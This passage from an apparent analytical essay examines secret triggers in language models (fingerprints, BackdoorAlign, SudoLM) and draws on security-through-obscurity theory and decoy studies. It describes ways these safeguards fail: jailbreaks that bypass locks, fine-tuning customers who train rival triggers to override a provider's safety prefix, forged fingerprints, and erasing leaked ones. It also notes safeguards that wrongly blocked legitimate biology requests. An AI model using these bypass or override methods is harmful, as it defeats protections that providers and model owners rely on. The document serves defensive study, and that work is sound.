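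The most durable version uses a small private component, called an adapter, which the publisher attaches to the suspected copy when testing it. Xu and colleagues fingerprinted 11 models and fine-tuned them into 51 altered ones, and all the fingerprints survived. But the publisher needs the copy's weights to attach the adapter. For copies that can only be queried, Xu and colleagues developed another version that writes the key into a short dialogue. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and later training data, every fingerprint still worked, and in the other, three quarters did.

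The dialogue version was more likely to respond to strings that were not its keys. In 10 of the 12 combinations, other random strings of the same kind triggered the reply less than 1 percent of the time, but in the other two they triggered it about 20 and 36 percent of the time. A copier who suspects a fingerprint therefore may not need to find the publisher's own strings, but would still have to know what kind of string to try.

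A publisher also has to be able to convince other people with a fingerprint, which limits how secret it can be. A dishonest publisher could pick a phrase that triggers the same reply in many models, or train a fingerprint into a rival's model and then claim to own that model. Xu and colleagues therefore want publishers to register their keys and adapters in advance with a trusted third party. They admit that setting up a fair and transparent third party may be harder than verifying fingerprints, and that a leak from it could help a copier search for the keys.

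### Which triggers have to be secret

The 2026 benchmark Backdoor4Good tests how reliably models learn such switches. Li and colleagues trained four open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 2) with seven to 13 billion weights. Each learned four behaviours separately: refusing harmful requests, adopting a style, unlocking medical answers and naming its maker. By default, they used 200 examples with the trigger and 200 without.

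In 14 of the 16 combinations, the trigger worked every time. Both exceptions were in Gemma 2, where the style trigger worked 94 percent of the time and the medical one 82 percent. Without the trigger, the behaviour appeared in at most 4 percent of tests. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 got close to perfect scores with only ten or twenty trigger examples, and triggers of five tokens were usually long enough.

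In Li and colleagues' tests, the switches mostly kept working after further training on general instructions, but training on computer code weakened some of them. Training one model on all four triggers worked well for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, but it made Gemma 2's medical trigger much less reliable. Giving each group of users its own key may therefore make some keys less reliable.

The benchmark also counts a refusal as correct when the safety trigger is present and as a false alarm when it is absent, even if the request is harmful. In the paper's example, the model without the trigger complies with a request for an app to evade speed cameras. A model must therefore be unsafe by default to get a perfect score, which is the reverse of what Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

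Li and colleagues are inconsistent about whether beneficial triggers are secret. They call such triggers typically transparent, but describe the ones in their experiments as "invisible to end users". Whether this inconsistency matters depends on what the trigger is used for.

A style trigger doesn't need to be secret, but a fingerprint must be kept from anyone who might copy the model. A safety trigger needs to be secret only where an attacker can influence training, as in a fine-tuning service, because elsewhere anyone who types it just gets a refusal. An unlocking trigger must be secret if users type it themselves. Li and colleagues give "AdminMode:" as an example of a phrase that could act as a credential, but it would be a terrible password. It would be acceptable if only the owner's software could write to the part of the prompt where the trigger has to appear, but then the software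 would provide the protection.

Openness has advantages when a trigger doesn't need to be secret. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, a study of backdoor attacks, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) suggest replacing hidden triggers with reserved control words that put a model into a particular mode, such as safe or read-only. Developers could log each use and test the effect, which is hard to do with a trigger that few people know about.

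### The objection from ordinary access control

Critics of trained triggers ask why anyone would teach a model to recognise a password when ordinary software already does this well. A login system can give each user a different password, lock an account after several failures and cancel one person's access without affecting anyone else's. A trained trigger has none of these features unless the owner builds them around the model.

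Some companies decide who gets sensitive capabilities based on who the applicants are and what they do, rather than on a shared secret. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. An applicant can't pass on their identity and work to a stranger as easily as a secret phrase.

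| | Trained trigger | Password checked by software | Access by application |
|---|---|---|---|
| What opens the lock | A string the model has learned to recognise | An exact match with a stored record | The provider's approval of the applicant |
| What a near miss does | May sometimes work | Fails | Does not apply |
| How to remove one user | Retrain the model, if users share a trigger | Cancel one account | Withdraw one approval |
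| What the owner needs | A short training run | A server between the user and the model | A server, and people to review applications |

Anthropic's approach also weakens one of the arguments for SudoLM. Liu and colleagues objected to giving experts and the public separate models because a developer would have to train and maintain each one. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the previous generation already shared a base model, and that Mythos 5 dropped some restrictions for a small group of partners. A developer can therefore offer two levels of access without building two models from scratch.

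Access by application has its own drawbacks. Someone has to judge the applicants, and people with good reasons may have to wait or may never qualify. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that only a handful of organisations could use a model of this class until Anthropic released a safeguarded version less than three months later. The safeguards on a general version also block some legitimate work. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists an update that substantially reduced false positives from Fable 5's biology safeguards, so they had evidently been blocking requests they should have allowed. Liu and colleagues developed SudoLM in response to a similar complaint, that one policy for everyone shuts out qualified users.

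### What a trigger saves

The usual reply to the objection is that triggers take few resources, are easy to deploy and work with what an owner already runs. Li and Kim point out that individuals and small organisations increasingly own capable models, and that cryptographic protection is still resource-intensive and complicated to combine with models of this size. Backdoor4Good's training figures suggest that triggers do take few resources, since adding one behaviour took about two to four minutes and fit in the memory of a reasonably large graphics processor. At that speed, an owner that runs the model on its own servers could replace a trigger every week, but would have to check each time that the new trigger worked and the old one didn't.

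A login is also cheap, so cost alone is a weak argument against it. Liu and colleagues make the better argument that a login identifies the user but doesn't determine what the model should leave out. The pharmacy chain can move its own dosing tables into a password-protected database, but it can't move what the model learned about drugs from textbooks and websites, because that knowledge is in the weights. The chain could filter the model's output to keep restricted answers from the public. Liu and colleagues object that a model without information about the user will often mix public and restricted knowledge in one answer, so the filter would block answers to many questions that the model could have answered safely. They didn't test a filter, however, and a good one might have the model try again after a blocked answer.

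The two mechanisms can also work together. The chain's pharmacists could log in with ordinary passwords, and the server could then add a random trigger to their messages before passing them to the model. The model would still answer pharmacists and the public differently, but no pharmacist would see the trigger, and the chain could cancel one person's account without retraining the model. The trigger would be more like a credential that two programs share than a password that people remember, and it could leak from fewer places. The trigger would still have to be hard to guess, because a member of the public might type something that has the same effect.

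Ordinary access control suits the other designs less well. A fine-tuning customer who uploads harmful examples has already logged in and paid, so the provider's alternatives are to screen the uploads or check the model's replies. A publisher whose model has been copied can't put a login on somebody else's server. The objection is therefore strongest against SudoLM, where a password could serve much of the same purpose.

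## The case for secrecy as one layer

A secret may be worth keeping even if it isn't strong enough to serve as a key. Suppose the pharmacy chain puts its dosing answers behind a staff login, filters the assistant's replies, and also trains the assistant to give those answers only after it receives the phrase "copper heron". An attacker who learns the phrase still has to get past the login and the filter. Defenders of layered secrecy expect the phrase only to add to these protections. The security writer Daniel Miessler argues that anything that makes a system harder to find, target or attack makes it more secure.

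The claim is hard to deny in this general form, and even critics of obscurity such as Hall and colleagues concede something like it. The practical value of a particular secret depends on how much effort it adds for an attacker, and for how long.

### Swire's covered pit

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, a 2001 draft, Peter Swire asks why programmers distrust secrecy when soldiers rely on it. Swire is a law professor who had worked on privacy and computer security in the Clinton White House. He starts with the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first intruder to come down the path may well fall in, but the next will have heard about the pit and will walk around it.

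Swire developed the idea into a model in a 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises. In this model, the value of a hidden defence depends on how well it works against a first attack, how many attacks follow, how much attackers learn from each, how well they share what they learn, and how readily the defender can change the defence. Swire calls a defence "unique" to the extent that each attack on it is like a first attack. Secrecy works well when uniqueness is high. It works badly for most firewalls, mass-market programs and ciphers, which have low uniqueness because anyone can attack them easily and repeatedly.

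Attackers learn more from some defences than from others. Someone who sees a companion fall into a pit knows where it is, but an intruder can walk past a hidden camera and learn nothing. Swire therefore thinks surveillance gains more from secrecy than firewalls do. A model fingerprint is like the camera, because the owner of a copied model may never notice one odd query among thousands. The publisher reveals the fingerprint only by using it in public. Instructional Fingerprinting has ten keys, but a publisher who reveals one may not be able to save the other nine for later, because all ten produce the same reply and a copier who saw one could block the rest.

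When one attacker discovers a secret and shares it, others can use it too. Swire gives the example of video game "cheats", such as codes that make a player invulnerable, which fans post online soon after a game's release. A leaked unlocking trigger could spread in the same way. But Swire also found, from interviews with network security experts, that knowledge of attacks often spreads more slowly than people assume. Many attackers follow someone else's instructions step by step and get stuck if one step fails, so a secret can stop them even if it doesn't stop an expert.

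The defender can also change the secret so that a repeated attack is no more informed than a first one. The one-time pad takes this to the extreme by using a fresh random key for every message, so progress on one message doesn't help with the next. BackdoorAlign could come close to this if the provider drew a new prefix for every training job. A shared unlocking phrase that the owner seldom changes gives little of this protection.

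None of these quantities is easy to measure. In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack says the amount attackers learn, which Swire labels L, is harder to estimate than the article allows. Swire agreed in a comment that it is often hard to estimate. A defender who underestimates L will assume that an attack takes weeks when it takes days.

### Whom disclosure helps

The same article sorts disclosures by how much they help each side, which gives four cases.

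| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

In the open source case, attackers already know about a weakness or could easily find it, while outside experts can suggest repairs. In the military case, such as publishing the location of a minefield, disclosure helps the enemy and the defenders learn nothing from it. In the information sharing case, a warning is useful to both sides, so defenders try to share it only with people they trust. In the public domain case, the information is already so widely available that disclosing it again makes little difference.

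One safeguard can involve all four cases. The method for training a trigger fits the open source case fairly well, since researchers can test and improve it. The phrase "copper heron" belongs in the military case. A new way of getting past many companies' triggers would call for information sharing, and the fact that chatbots refuse some medical questions is already in the public domain. Secrecy should therefore be decided separately for each piece of information about a safeguard.

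Swire thinks secrecy is useful more often than open-source advocates admit, because their case assumes that disclosure hardly helps attackers, that it leads to better designs, and that those designs reach the other people who need them. The last assumption fails for faulty triggers in models that people have already downloaded. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* argues that disclosing software flaws often favours defenders, but that this depends on factors such as whether an adequate defence is possible, so we can't assume the same of other fields, including AI research.

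CITP replied to Swire that cryptographers also keep secrets, but can be more selective than soldiers about which ones. A general moving a troopship across an ocean can't encrypt the ship, and has no better option than keeping its route secret. Cryptographers prefer random keys partly because they can calculate how much work it takes to guess one, which they can't do for a method. This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to use obscurity as a layer, because how much protection it adds is a matter of opinion.

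### Attacking a program on one's own machine

Swire posted the 2004 article to Full Disclosure, a mailing list for security researchers, and asked for comments, some of which were harsh. One criticized passage describes a hypothetical program whose designer has set traps that freeze it permanently. In the 2001 version, the program has twelve ways in, eleven of which are traps. A hacker who has only one copy and needs it to keep working would have one chance in twelve of picking the safe way in, and would probably leave the program alone.

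Aitel (2004), who worked at the security company Immunity, called the article "academic fluff" and said the passage contained an obvious flaw. When Swire asked what the flaw was, Aitel explained that a researcher needs only one copy of a program and can run it as many times as necessary, restoring it to an earlier state if it freezes.

Swire replied that attackers can't always do this, for instance when the program runs on someone else's system and they have only occasional access to it. Other list members had suggested that a program could modify its own code to resist such attempts. Swire also thought Aitel had accepted the article's main idea, since Aitel's objection was about the number of attacks.

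Aitel disagreed, writing that Swire used "attack" to mean both studying a program for weaknesses and breaking into a particular computer. He argued that researchers usually study programs on machines they control completely, where self-modifying code is no obstacle because they can always reset the machine to its starting state. He made an exception for web applications, where researchers look for weaknesses in a program that somebody else is running.

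Aitel was right about the example, and his exception for programs that somebody else runs is the important case for AI models. It covers a chatbot on a company's servers, because attackers have to do their research in view of the defender. A downloaded model falls under Aitel's ordinary case. Barry Fitzgerald, another member of the list, made a similar distinction in a message that Swire answered. He wrote that advocates of free software demand openness about programs that people receive, and that someone who never distributes a program owes nobody an explanation of it. He also thought that anyone who owns a locked box will eventually work out what is inside.

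Aitel also complained that the article claimed secrecy can be "effective" without defining the word, which in his trade had come to mean a good return on the money spent. This complaint applies to layered secrecy generally, because a layer that adds some effort for attackers may still be a poor use of the defender's time.

### Anderson's symmetry

A different argument suggests that, in the long run, openness makes no difference at all. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, starts from the statistics of software testing. Testers find the obvious bugs in the first few minutes and the obscure ones much later, if ever. In a large system, after t hours of testing and repair, the rate at which further testing turns up security failures is roughly

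K / t

where K depends on the quality of the original code.

Now suppose that closing the system makes every bug m times harder to find. The defenders' t hours of testing do only as much good as t/m hours would have done on an open system. More bugs therefore remain, and an attacker with open access would find them at a rate of K / (t/m), or mK/t. But the attacker doesn't have open access and also works m times more slowly, so the actual rate is

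(1/m) × (mK/t) = K/t

and m cancels out. Closing the system protects the remaining bugs from attackers to exactly the extent that it protected them from repair. Anderson cites an estimate that m is between 3 and 5 for mature software.

The result requires that there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, the bugs are independent and similarly distributed, people find them at random, and someone fixes each one as soon as it is found. Anderson, who had first made the argument in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, did not think real systems met these conditions. He compared the result to a theorem in economics that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue. In practice, governments that sold mobile phone licences under slightly different rules raised very different sums, and the theorem was useful because it helped economists see where to look for the reasons.

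The factor m cancels only if defenders and attackers are equally handicapped. Secrecy helps the defenders if they test with full access and the attackers have none, because the attackers' success rate then falls by a factor of m. Anderson expected this advantage to fade in commercial software, because tens of thousands of outside testers without the source code soon do far more testing than a few dozen insiders. A company that hosts a model can keep more of this advantage if its own testers use their access to the weights and do a large share of the testing.

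Other departures favour the attacker. Suppose a system has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one after about a thousand hours. Defenders who spend a million hours will find about a thousand, so the chance that they have already fixed the attacker's bug is about one in a thousand. Bugs can also be related, so that finding one leads to others. Banks had used special processors to protect cash machine PINs for some 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had looked at them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective.

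The bank processors are a warning about hidden-trigger safeguards, which few outsiders have attacked so far. Obscurity kept attackers away from the processors for years, but it also left related flaws for the first attackers to find. Anderson's equation applies less well to the trigger itself. It describes a large population of bugs that the defender doesn't know about and would like to fix, whereas a model has one trigger or a handful, and its owner already knows them. Outsiders can't improve a trigger such as "copper heron" by finding it. The symmetry argument applies better to the flaws around the trigger, such as inputs that bypass it.

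### Decoys against professional attackers

Swire and Anderson argue from principle. The best evidence comes from computer networks, where researchers have watched professionals attack hidden defences. One such defence is a decoy, a fake machine placed among real ones. Honest users have no reason to touch it, so anyone who does sets off an alert.

*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes a pilot study with a three-person red team, a group that organisations hire to attack their own systems. The team attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart. The first time, nobody told them about the decoys. Decoys made up 19 percent of the machines in their part of the network but drew 83 percent of the team's attempted break-ins. When attempts failed, the attackers blamed their typing or their tools.

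Before the second attack, the researchers told the team about the decoys. The team became more cautious but no better at telling which machines were fake. They avoided computers running Windows XP, where the decoys had fooled them before, and concentrated on Windows 7, although both systems ran on real and fake machines. In the third attack there were no decoys, but the researchers said there were. The team spent a lot of time looking for them, confidently labelled several real machines as fake, and never worked out that there were no decoys.

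For the last attack, the team received the decoy system's user guide and marketing material. They still found decoys harder to identify than they had expected, but they now knew what caused an alert and avoided setting one off, though they had to use slower, older methods. Knowing how the alerts worked was far more useful to them than knowing that decoys existed.

Three people who took every test in turn can't support firm conclusions. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the much larger Tularosa study, in which 139 professional red teamers worked alone for a day on identical copies of a test network. The network had 50 real machines, half running Windows and half Linux. Some participants also faced 50 decoys, which answered scans almost like real machines but could not be broken into. Some received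 a warning that said "There may be deception on the network." After excluding 16 people, mostly because of data problems or a late start, the researchers had four groups.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| **No decoys** | 35 people | 28 people |
| **50 decoys** | 30 people | 30 people |

Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before breaking into a real machine. The attack participants used most was EternalBlue, then a fairly new attack on Windows. It failed twice as often when decoys were present and succeeded 65 percent less often. Of the commands that named a target, 52 percent were aimed at decoys, which is about what random choice would produce, since half the machines were decoys. Unlike the pilot team, the participants were not especially drawn to the decoys, but they couldn't avoid them either.

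The warning made attackers do worse on several measures. Participants with both decoys and a warning targeted twice as many decoys, on average, as those with decoys alone, and misidentified 45 percent more machines. Only 25 percent of the participants with both tried to use stolen passwords or other credentials, compared with 53 percent of those with neither. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues concluded that decoys combined with a warning affected attackers most. Earlier work had disagreed on this point, and one survey had found deception significantly more effective when attackers were unaware of it.

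However, the evidence that a warning helps is mixed. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) quotes Ferguson-Walter's thesis on the same study, which found significantly more decoy alerts among participants who had decoys but no warning. The measures differ, since one person can try many decoys once each while another tries a few repeatedly, but it isn't clear that this explains the result. It seems safe to say that the warning did not make the decoys useless, but it is less certain whether defenders should advertise them.

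The setting also partly favoured the decoys. Participants had one day for the task, while over half of those surveyed said their usual jobs lasted a week or more. With more time, they might have learned to recognise the decoys. Adding 50 decoys also doubled the number of machines to examine, which would slow anyone down, though decoys on a real network would do the same. Nobody was defending the network, so participants could be as noisy as they liked.

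In another controlled experiment, reported in *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues planted deceptions on the computers themselves and asked participants to steal particular information from a virtual network. Significantly fewer participants succeeded when the deceptions were present, and those who did took significantly longer. Ferguson-Walter reports that participants spent 3.5 times as many minutes trying to connect to decoys as they spent on real machines.

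### Why a known decoy still works

An attacker who knows that a network contains decoys still doesn't know which machines they are. In this respect decoys follow Kerckhoffs's principle, with their arrangement as the key. But the arrangement is a poor key, because an attacker who identifies a single real machine can attack it at once, whereas a cipher key is useless until the attacker has all of it. Decoys protect the network because checking each machine takes time and may set off an alert.

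An attacker also learns very little from a failed attempt, because an attack on a real machine can fail through a typing error, a faulty tool or a patch that closed the hole. According to *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense*, attackers keep treating decoys as real even when the evidence points the other way, a confirmation bias that arises because most things on a network are real.

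*Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021) also applies this explanation to honeytokens, fake passwords or files that raise an alert when someone uses them.

Suspicion itself can hinder an attacker. An attacker who expects decoys can mistakenly leave a real machine alone, as the pilot team did when it avoided every Windows XP computer. According to *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021), Tularosa participants who believed deception was in use were also more likely to express confusion and self-doubt and to become frustrated.

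Only part of this carries over to a hidden trigger. The pharmacy chain could announce that its assistant has a trigger without saying what it is. But an attacker who guesses "silver heron" gets an ordinary refusal, loses a few seconds and alerts no one. The chain would have to add a decoy, for example by putting a fake unlocking phrase in an internal document and having its server report anyone who types it. This decoy would be outside the model, so an attacker with the weights couldn't study it as they could the trapdoor defence. But it would work only while the chain runs the model itself.

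### Hosted and downloaded models

Swire's variables come out very differently for the same unlocking phrase depending on where the model runs.

| | Model on the owner's servers | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| First attack | Likely to fail if the phrase is hard to guess | Likely to fail if the phrase is hard to guess |
| Number of attacks | As many as the owner permits | As many as the attacker's computers can run |
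| Learning | From replies only | From replies and from the weights |
| Sharing | Easy, but the owner may notice a leaked phrase in use | Easy, and the owner sees nothing |
| Altering the defence | Retrain and replace the model | Impossible in copies already downloaded |

Some invented numbers illustrate the gap. Suppose the trigger is a two-word phrase with 100 million possibilities, as before, and the model needs both words. If a website allows each account 1,000 guesses a day, one person would need about 274 years to try them all, and a thousand people dividing the list would need 100 days. Someone who has downloaded the model and can test 1,000 phrases a second would finish in about 28 hours, without telling anybody.

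Retraining the model to use a new phrase every week roughly doubles the average time it takes to guess the phrase. The thousand people would find a fixed phrase after 50 days on average. If the chain changes it weekly, they have a 7 percent chance each week and succeed after about 97 days on average. Changing the phrase helps much more against a leak, because a stolen phrase stops working within a week. A long random string makes guessing hopeless in both settings, but someone who has the weights may have better methods than guessing.

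A secret trigger can be a reasonable layer of protection in a hosted model, even if it isn't perfectly secure, because the owner can limit guesses, watch for suspicious ones and replace a trigger that leaks. The owner can do none of this for a downloaded model, so the mechanism depends on secrecy alone, which defenders of layered secrecy say they want to avoid.

### What one more layer adds

Layers are worth most when they fail separately. As an illustration, suppose that in a given year an attacker has a 5 percent chance of getting past the pharmacy chain's login and a 20 percent chance of getting past its filter. If these are independent, the chance of getting past both is

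0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1 percent

Adding a trigger that the attacker has a 10 percent chance of discovering reduces this to 0.1 percent. On these assumptions, even a weak secret makes the system ten times safer.

However, this estimate depends mostly on the assumption that the login and the trigger fail independently. If pharmacists type the phrase themselves, a fraudulent email that tricks one of them into revealing a password could also ask for the phrase. If every attacker who gets past the login does so this way, the trigger would add no protection and the chance would stay at 1 percent.

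Having the server add the trigger after login solves that problem and creates another, because the server now holds everything. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that someone breaks into it and defeats all the layers at once. The total risk is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 3.0 percent without the trigger

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1 percent with it

The trigger that made the system ten times safer now removes less than a third of the risk. If the chain left out the trigger and instead halved the chance of a break-in to 1 percent, the total risk would be about 2.0 percent. Securing the server would therefore reduce the risk slightly more than the trigger does, and it would also protect whatever else the server holds.

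## Whether the protection holds while the trigger is secret

Someone who has never heard of "copper heron" may still get the restricted answers, because the trigger is only one of many things in the input that affect a model's reply. The pharmacy chain's risk estimate assumed that an attacker has to discover the trigger to get those answers.

A safeguard that depends on a secret trigger can fail in three ways before anyone guesses or steals the trigger. In a bypass, the attacker gets the forbidden result another way, without the trigger. In an override, the attacker trains a competing trigger into the model. In exposure through use, the owner has to reveal the trigger to benefit from it.

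The best evidence on SudoLM, BackdoorAlign and Instructional Fingerprinting comes from Li and Kim, who retested all three on the six properties for which they want evidence, from effectiveness to reliability. They mainly used Llama-2-7B and its chat version, open-weight models from 2023 with seven billion parameters. They built on the designers' published code for BackdoorAlign and Instructional Fingerprinting. SudoLM had no official code, so they rebuilt it from the paper's description, and some of its poor results may come from the rebuild.

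### Bypassing the lock

When Li and Kim asked the rebuilt SudoLM model medical questions directly, without the key, it gave out restricted content 0.27 percent of the time. Under a known jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to answer what it would normally refuse, the rate was 45.73 percent. The jailbreak works by influencing how the model's reply begins. Not every chat service lets users do that, but on those that do, a longer or more random key wouldn't help, because the attack doesn't involve the key.

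The trigger was supposed to cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, but if a jailbreak also gets past it 46 percent of the time, the risk falls only to about 0.5 percent. An attacker who can keep trying different questions would have a higher chance of success.

The narrower lock, on facts about a tenth of the 200 invented authors, did much worse, leaking on 66.94 percent of direct requests and 85.56 percent of jailbreak attempts. Li and Kim don't explain why their accuracy figures for this lock imply a lower rate for direct requests, about 42 percent, but even that is far too high for a lock.

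Legitimate users also got refusals and wrong answers. The medical model refused about 9 percent of the questions it should have answered. Even with the correct key, the model with the narrower lock answered questions about a restricted author correctly only 42.5 percent of the time, and it often made something up when it didn't. A model simply trained on the same facts was correct 87.5 percent of the time.

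Training the medical model on three times as many public questions reduced wrongful refusals from 9.2 to 6.4 percent but, judging by the precision figures, raised leaks on direct requests from about 0.3 to 6 percent. A designer can move the boundary between answering and refusing, but in this test every move that reduced wrongful refusals also increased leaks.

BackdoorAlign did no better against the same kind of jailbreak. The attack success rate against it rose from 5.45 to 94.55 percent, almost the same as for a compromised model with no defence. Li and Kim treat this as a weakness inherited from the underlying model, since BackdoorAlign is meant to resist harmful training data rather than clever prompts. That is fair, but a provider would still need a separate defence against jailbreaks.

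### Overriding the provider's prefix

A fine-tuning customer doesn't know BackdoorAlign's secret prefix but controls most of the training data. Li and Kim tested an attack in which the customer adds 11 harmful examples marked with a different random string, to compete with the provider's 11 safety examples. Attack success rose from about 5.5 percent to 18.76 percent (their appendix gives 18.86). When all the harmful examples were marked with the customer's string, attack success reached 26.79 percent.

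The model learned to respond to both the provider's trigger and the customer's from examples, and it has no rule that the provider's takes priority. When both are present, its behaviour depends on which learned association is stronger. In ordinary software, a customer who invents a second administrator password gains nothing, because the login system doesn't learn passwords from customers.

The override was only partial, since the model still refused more than four in five harmful requests, whereas without BackdoorAlign it had answered about 95 percent of them. The result also depended on training settings, such as how many times the model went through the data. With 11 rival examples, success ranged from 12.83 to 33.21 percent across five settings. Li and Kim give a comparison without the rival trigger for only one of these settings, so some of them may have weakened the defence by themselves.

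A provider could respond by adding more safety examples or by screening uploads for strange recurring strings. Li and Kim didn't test either. Screening would probably catch a random string more easily than an innocent-looking sentence.

Li and Kim also trained a second fingerprint into a model that already had one, and both fingerprints worked. The false ownership claims that Instructional Fingerprinting raises as a concern are therefore possible in practice.

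### Fingerprints that answer to strangers

All eight fingerprints that Li and Kim planted in Llama-2-7B worked every time, but many inputs that were not fingerprints also worked.

| Input | Number of tests | Gave the fingerprint reply |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt, only the marker that starts every text | 2,000 | 0.7% |
| The marker and the words "fingerprint message" | 2,000 | 1.4% |
| Unrelated text in a template similar to the real one | 112 | 50.9% |
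| Unrelated text in the exact template | 112 | 47.3% |
| A string made like the real keys, in a similar template | 8 | 100% |
| A string made like the real keys, in the exact template | 8 | 100% |

The designers had reported a rate of 0.05 percent with no prompt and, in most of their tests, less than 1 percent with random strings resembling the real keys. Eight prompts are too few to establish a rate of 100 percent, but eight hits in a row would be practically impossible if the true rate were 1 percent. The two teams used different numbers of keys and ordinary examples, which may explain some of the gap.

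To see why the wrong strings worked, Li and Kim looked at the model's attention, a measure of which parts of the input it draws on as it writes. With both right and wrong strings, attention in the last three layers concentrated on the first template token after the string. They cautiously suggest that the model had learned to recognise the template more than the secret inside it. If so, the design accidentally breaks Kerckhoffs's rule. The random string was supposed to be the key, but much of the key would be the template, which was supposed to be part of the public method.

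Longer training didn't obviously help. When Li and Kim increased the passes through the data from three to eight, the share of empty prompts that produced the fingerprint reply rose from 0.7 to 0.9 percent, a difference of about four responses in 2,000 that could be chance. But the total number of times the telltale phrase appeared more than tripled, from 17 to 59, which makes it easier for a copier to notice.

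An owner who publicly proves that a model was copied reveals the fingerprint's trigger and reply, even if the fingerprint is perfectly precise. Li and Kim tried two ways of removing a fingerprint whose trigger and reply had leaked, and both reduced its success rate from 100 percent to zero. They conclude that the owner must discard a fingerprint after one public use and train in a new one. A fingerprint would last longer if the owner showed the proof privately to a judge or arbitrator.

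Pharmacists who type an unlocking phrase expose it a little every day to colleagues, screen recordings and chat logs, whereas BackdoorAlign's prefix can stay on the provider's server.

### After an ordinary update

Owners retrain models for reasons unrelated to security, and a safeguard has to survive this. The fingerprints survived completely when Li and Kim trained the protected models further on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of general instructions. They also survived training on mathematics problems and the removal of the least important fifth of the model's weights. They began to fail only when Li and Kim removed around 40 percent of the weights and then retrained the model.

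BackdoorAlign's attack success rate rose slightly after further training, from 5.45 percent to 8 percent with Alpaca and 7.27 percent with Dolly. But Li and Kim included the provider's safety examples again in that training. A real provider could do the same, so the test is realistic, but it shows that the provider can renew the protection, not that the protection lasts by itself.

SudoLM got no such renewal, and its lock largely came undone. Suppose, in the proportions Li and Kim used, that a medical test has 300 questions the model should answer and 100 restricted ones asked without the key. Their precision and recall figures imply the following:

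| | Answered, of 300 it should answer | Leaked, of 100 it should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 272 | Fewer than 1 |
| After Dolly | 279 | 35 |
| After Alpaca | 271 | 85 |

This model lost most of its lock without being attacked. An owner who updated it with harmless general examples and didn't repeat the access tests would have had no reason to suspect the loss. For the narrower lock, the usual summary figure was misleading. Accuracy rose from 67 to 79 percent after the Dolly update, while leaks, by the same arithmetic, rose from about 42 to 83 percent. Most of the test questions were public, so a model that answered nearly everything scored better.

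The safeguards also affected ordinary performance differently. Fingerprinting had almost no effect. SudoLM's medical lock lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, from 41.83 to 36.46 percent, but barely changed its scores on most other tests. The narrower lock lowered the score on school mathematics problems from 13.49 to 6.14 percent. BackdoorAlign lowered the mathematics score from 24.03 to 18.35 percent, though some of that loss may come from the customer's harmful examples, which were used in the same training run.

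### How much the trigger governs

Li and Kim explain the pattern with two features of the link between trigger and behaviour, which they call behaviour density and decision complexity. Behaviour density is roughly how much of the model's output the trigger governs. A fingerprint governs one short reply, whereas a lock on medicine governs everything the model might write about illness and drugs. Decision complexity is how much the model has to work out before it responds. A fingerprinted model only has to recall a memorised pair, while a BackdoorAlign model has to detect whether the prefix is present. A SudoLM model has to determine both whether the question is restricted and whether the key is present, and the training examples teach these distinctions only indirectly.

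A trigger that governs a broad range of output overlaps with the model's ordinary behaviour, which makes it more likely to harm performance and to be overwritten by later training. A complex decision leaves a blurry boundary that a jailbreak can exploit. The ranking fits this account reasonably well. Fingerprints were the most durable and did the least damage, SudoLM did worst, and BackdoorAlign was in between.

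SudoLM's two locks fit this pattern less well, because the lock on 20 authors governs far less of the model's output than the lock on medicine, yet it leaked far more on direct requests. Both locks require the same two judgements, so the number of steps can't explain the difference either. A more likely explanation is that one of the judgements was harder for the author lock. Medical questions look quite different from general ones, but questions about restricted and public authors look the same, so the model has to remember which names are restricted. The similarity between restricted and permitted questions may therefore matter more than how much of the output the trigger governs.

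Fingerprints are also an awkward case, because Li and Kim's conference slides place them in the "most secure" part of the scheme, although wrong triggers set them off more easily than they did any other safeguard. This fits the paper's warning that memorised links are prone to collisions. A simple, narrow link is therefore safer in some respects and riskier in others, so the scheme can't be used to rank designs until the owner decides which failures matter.

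Three designs are too few to separate narrow behaviour from simple decisions, because one design has both the narrowest behaviour and the simplest decision. A better test would vary only the size of the restricted topic while keeping the kind of question the same, then do the reverse.

Li and Kim also made a few checks on other small models. Fingerprints again worked every time on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and BackdoorAlign cut attack success on Llama-3.1-8B from 94.7 to 6.9 percent. Li and Kim didn't try SudoLM on a newer model because it had already done poorly on Llama 2, even though its designers had reported 99.8 percent accuracy on Llama 3.

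One clear example is enough to show that protection may fail while the trigger remains secret, so results from one old model family can establish this, but not how often it would happen on a current model. A more capable model might learn a sharper boundary around its trigger and resist this particular jailbreak, but it might also generalise from the trigger in ways that a small model doesn't. The rates are a reason to repeat the tests on whatever model an owner plans to use.

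### Forced refusals

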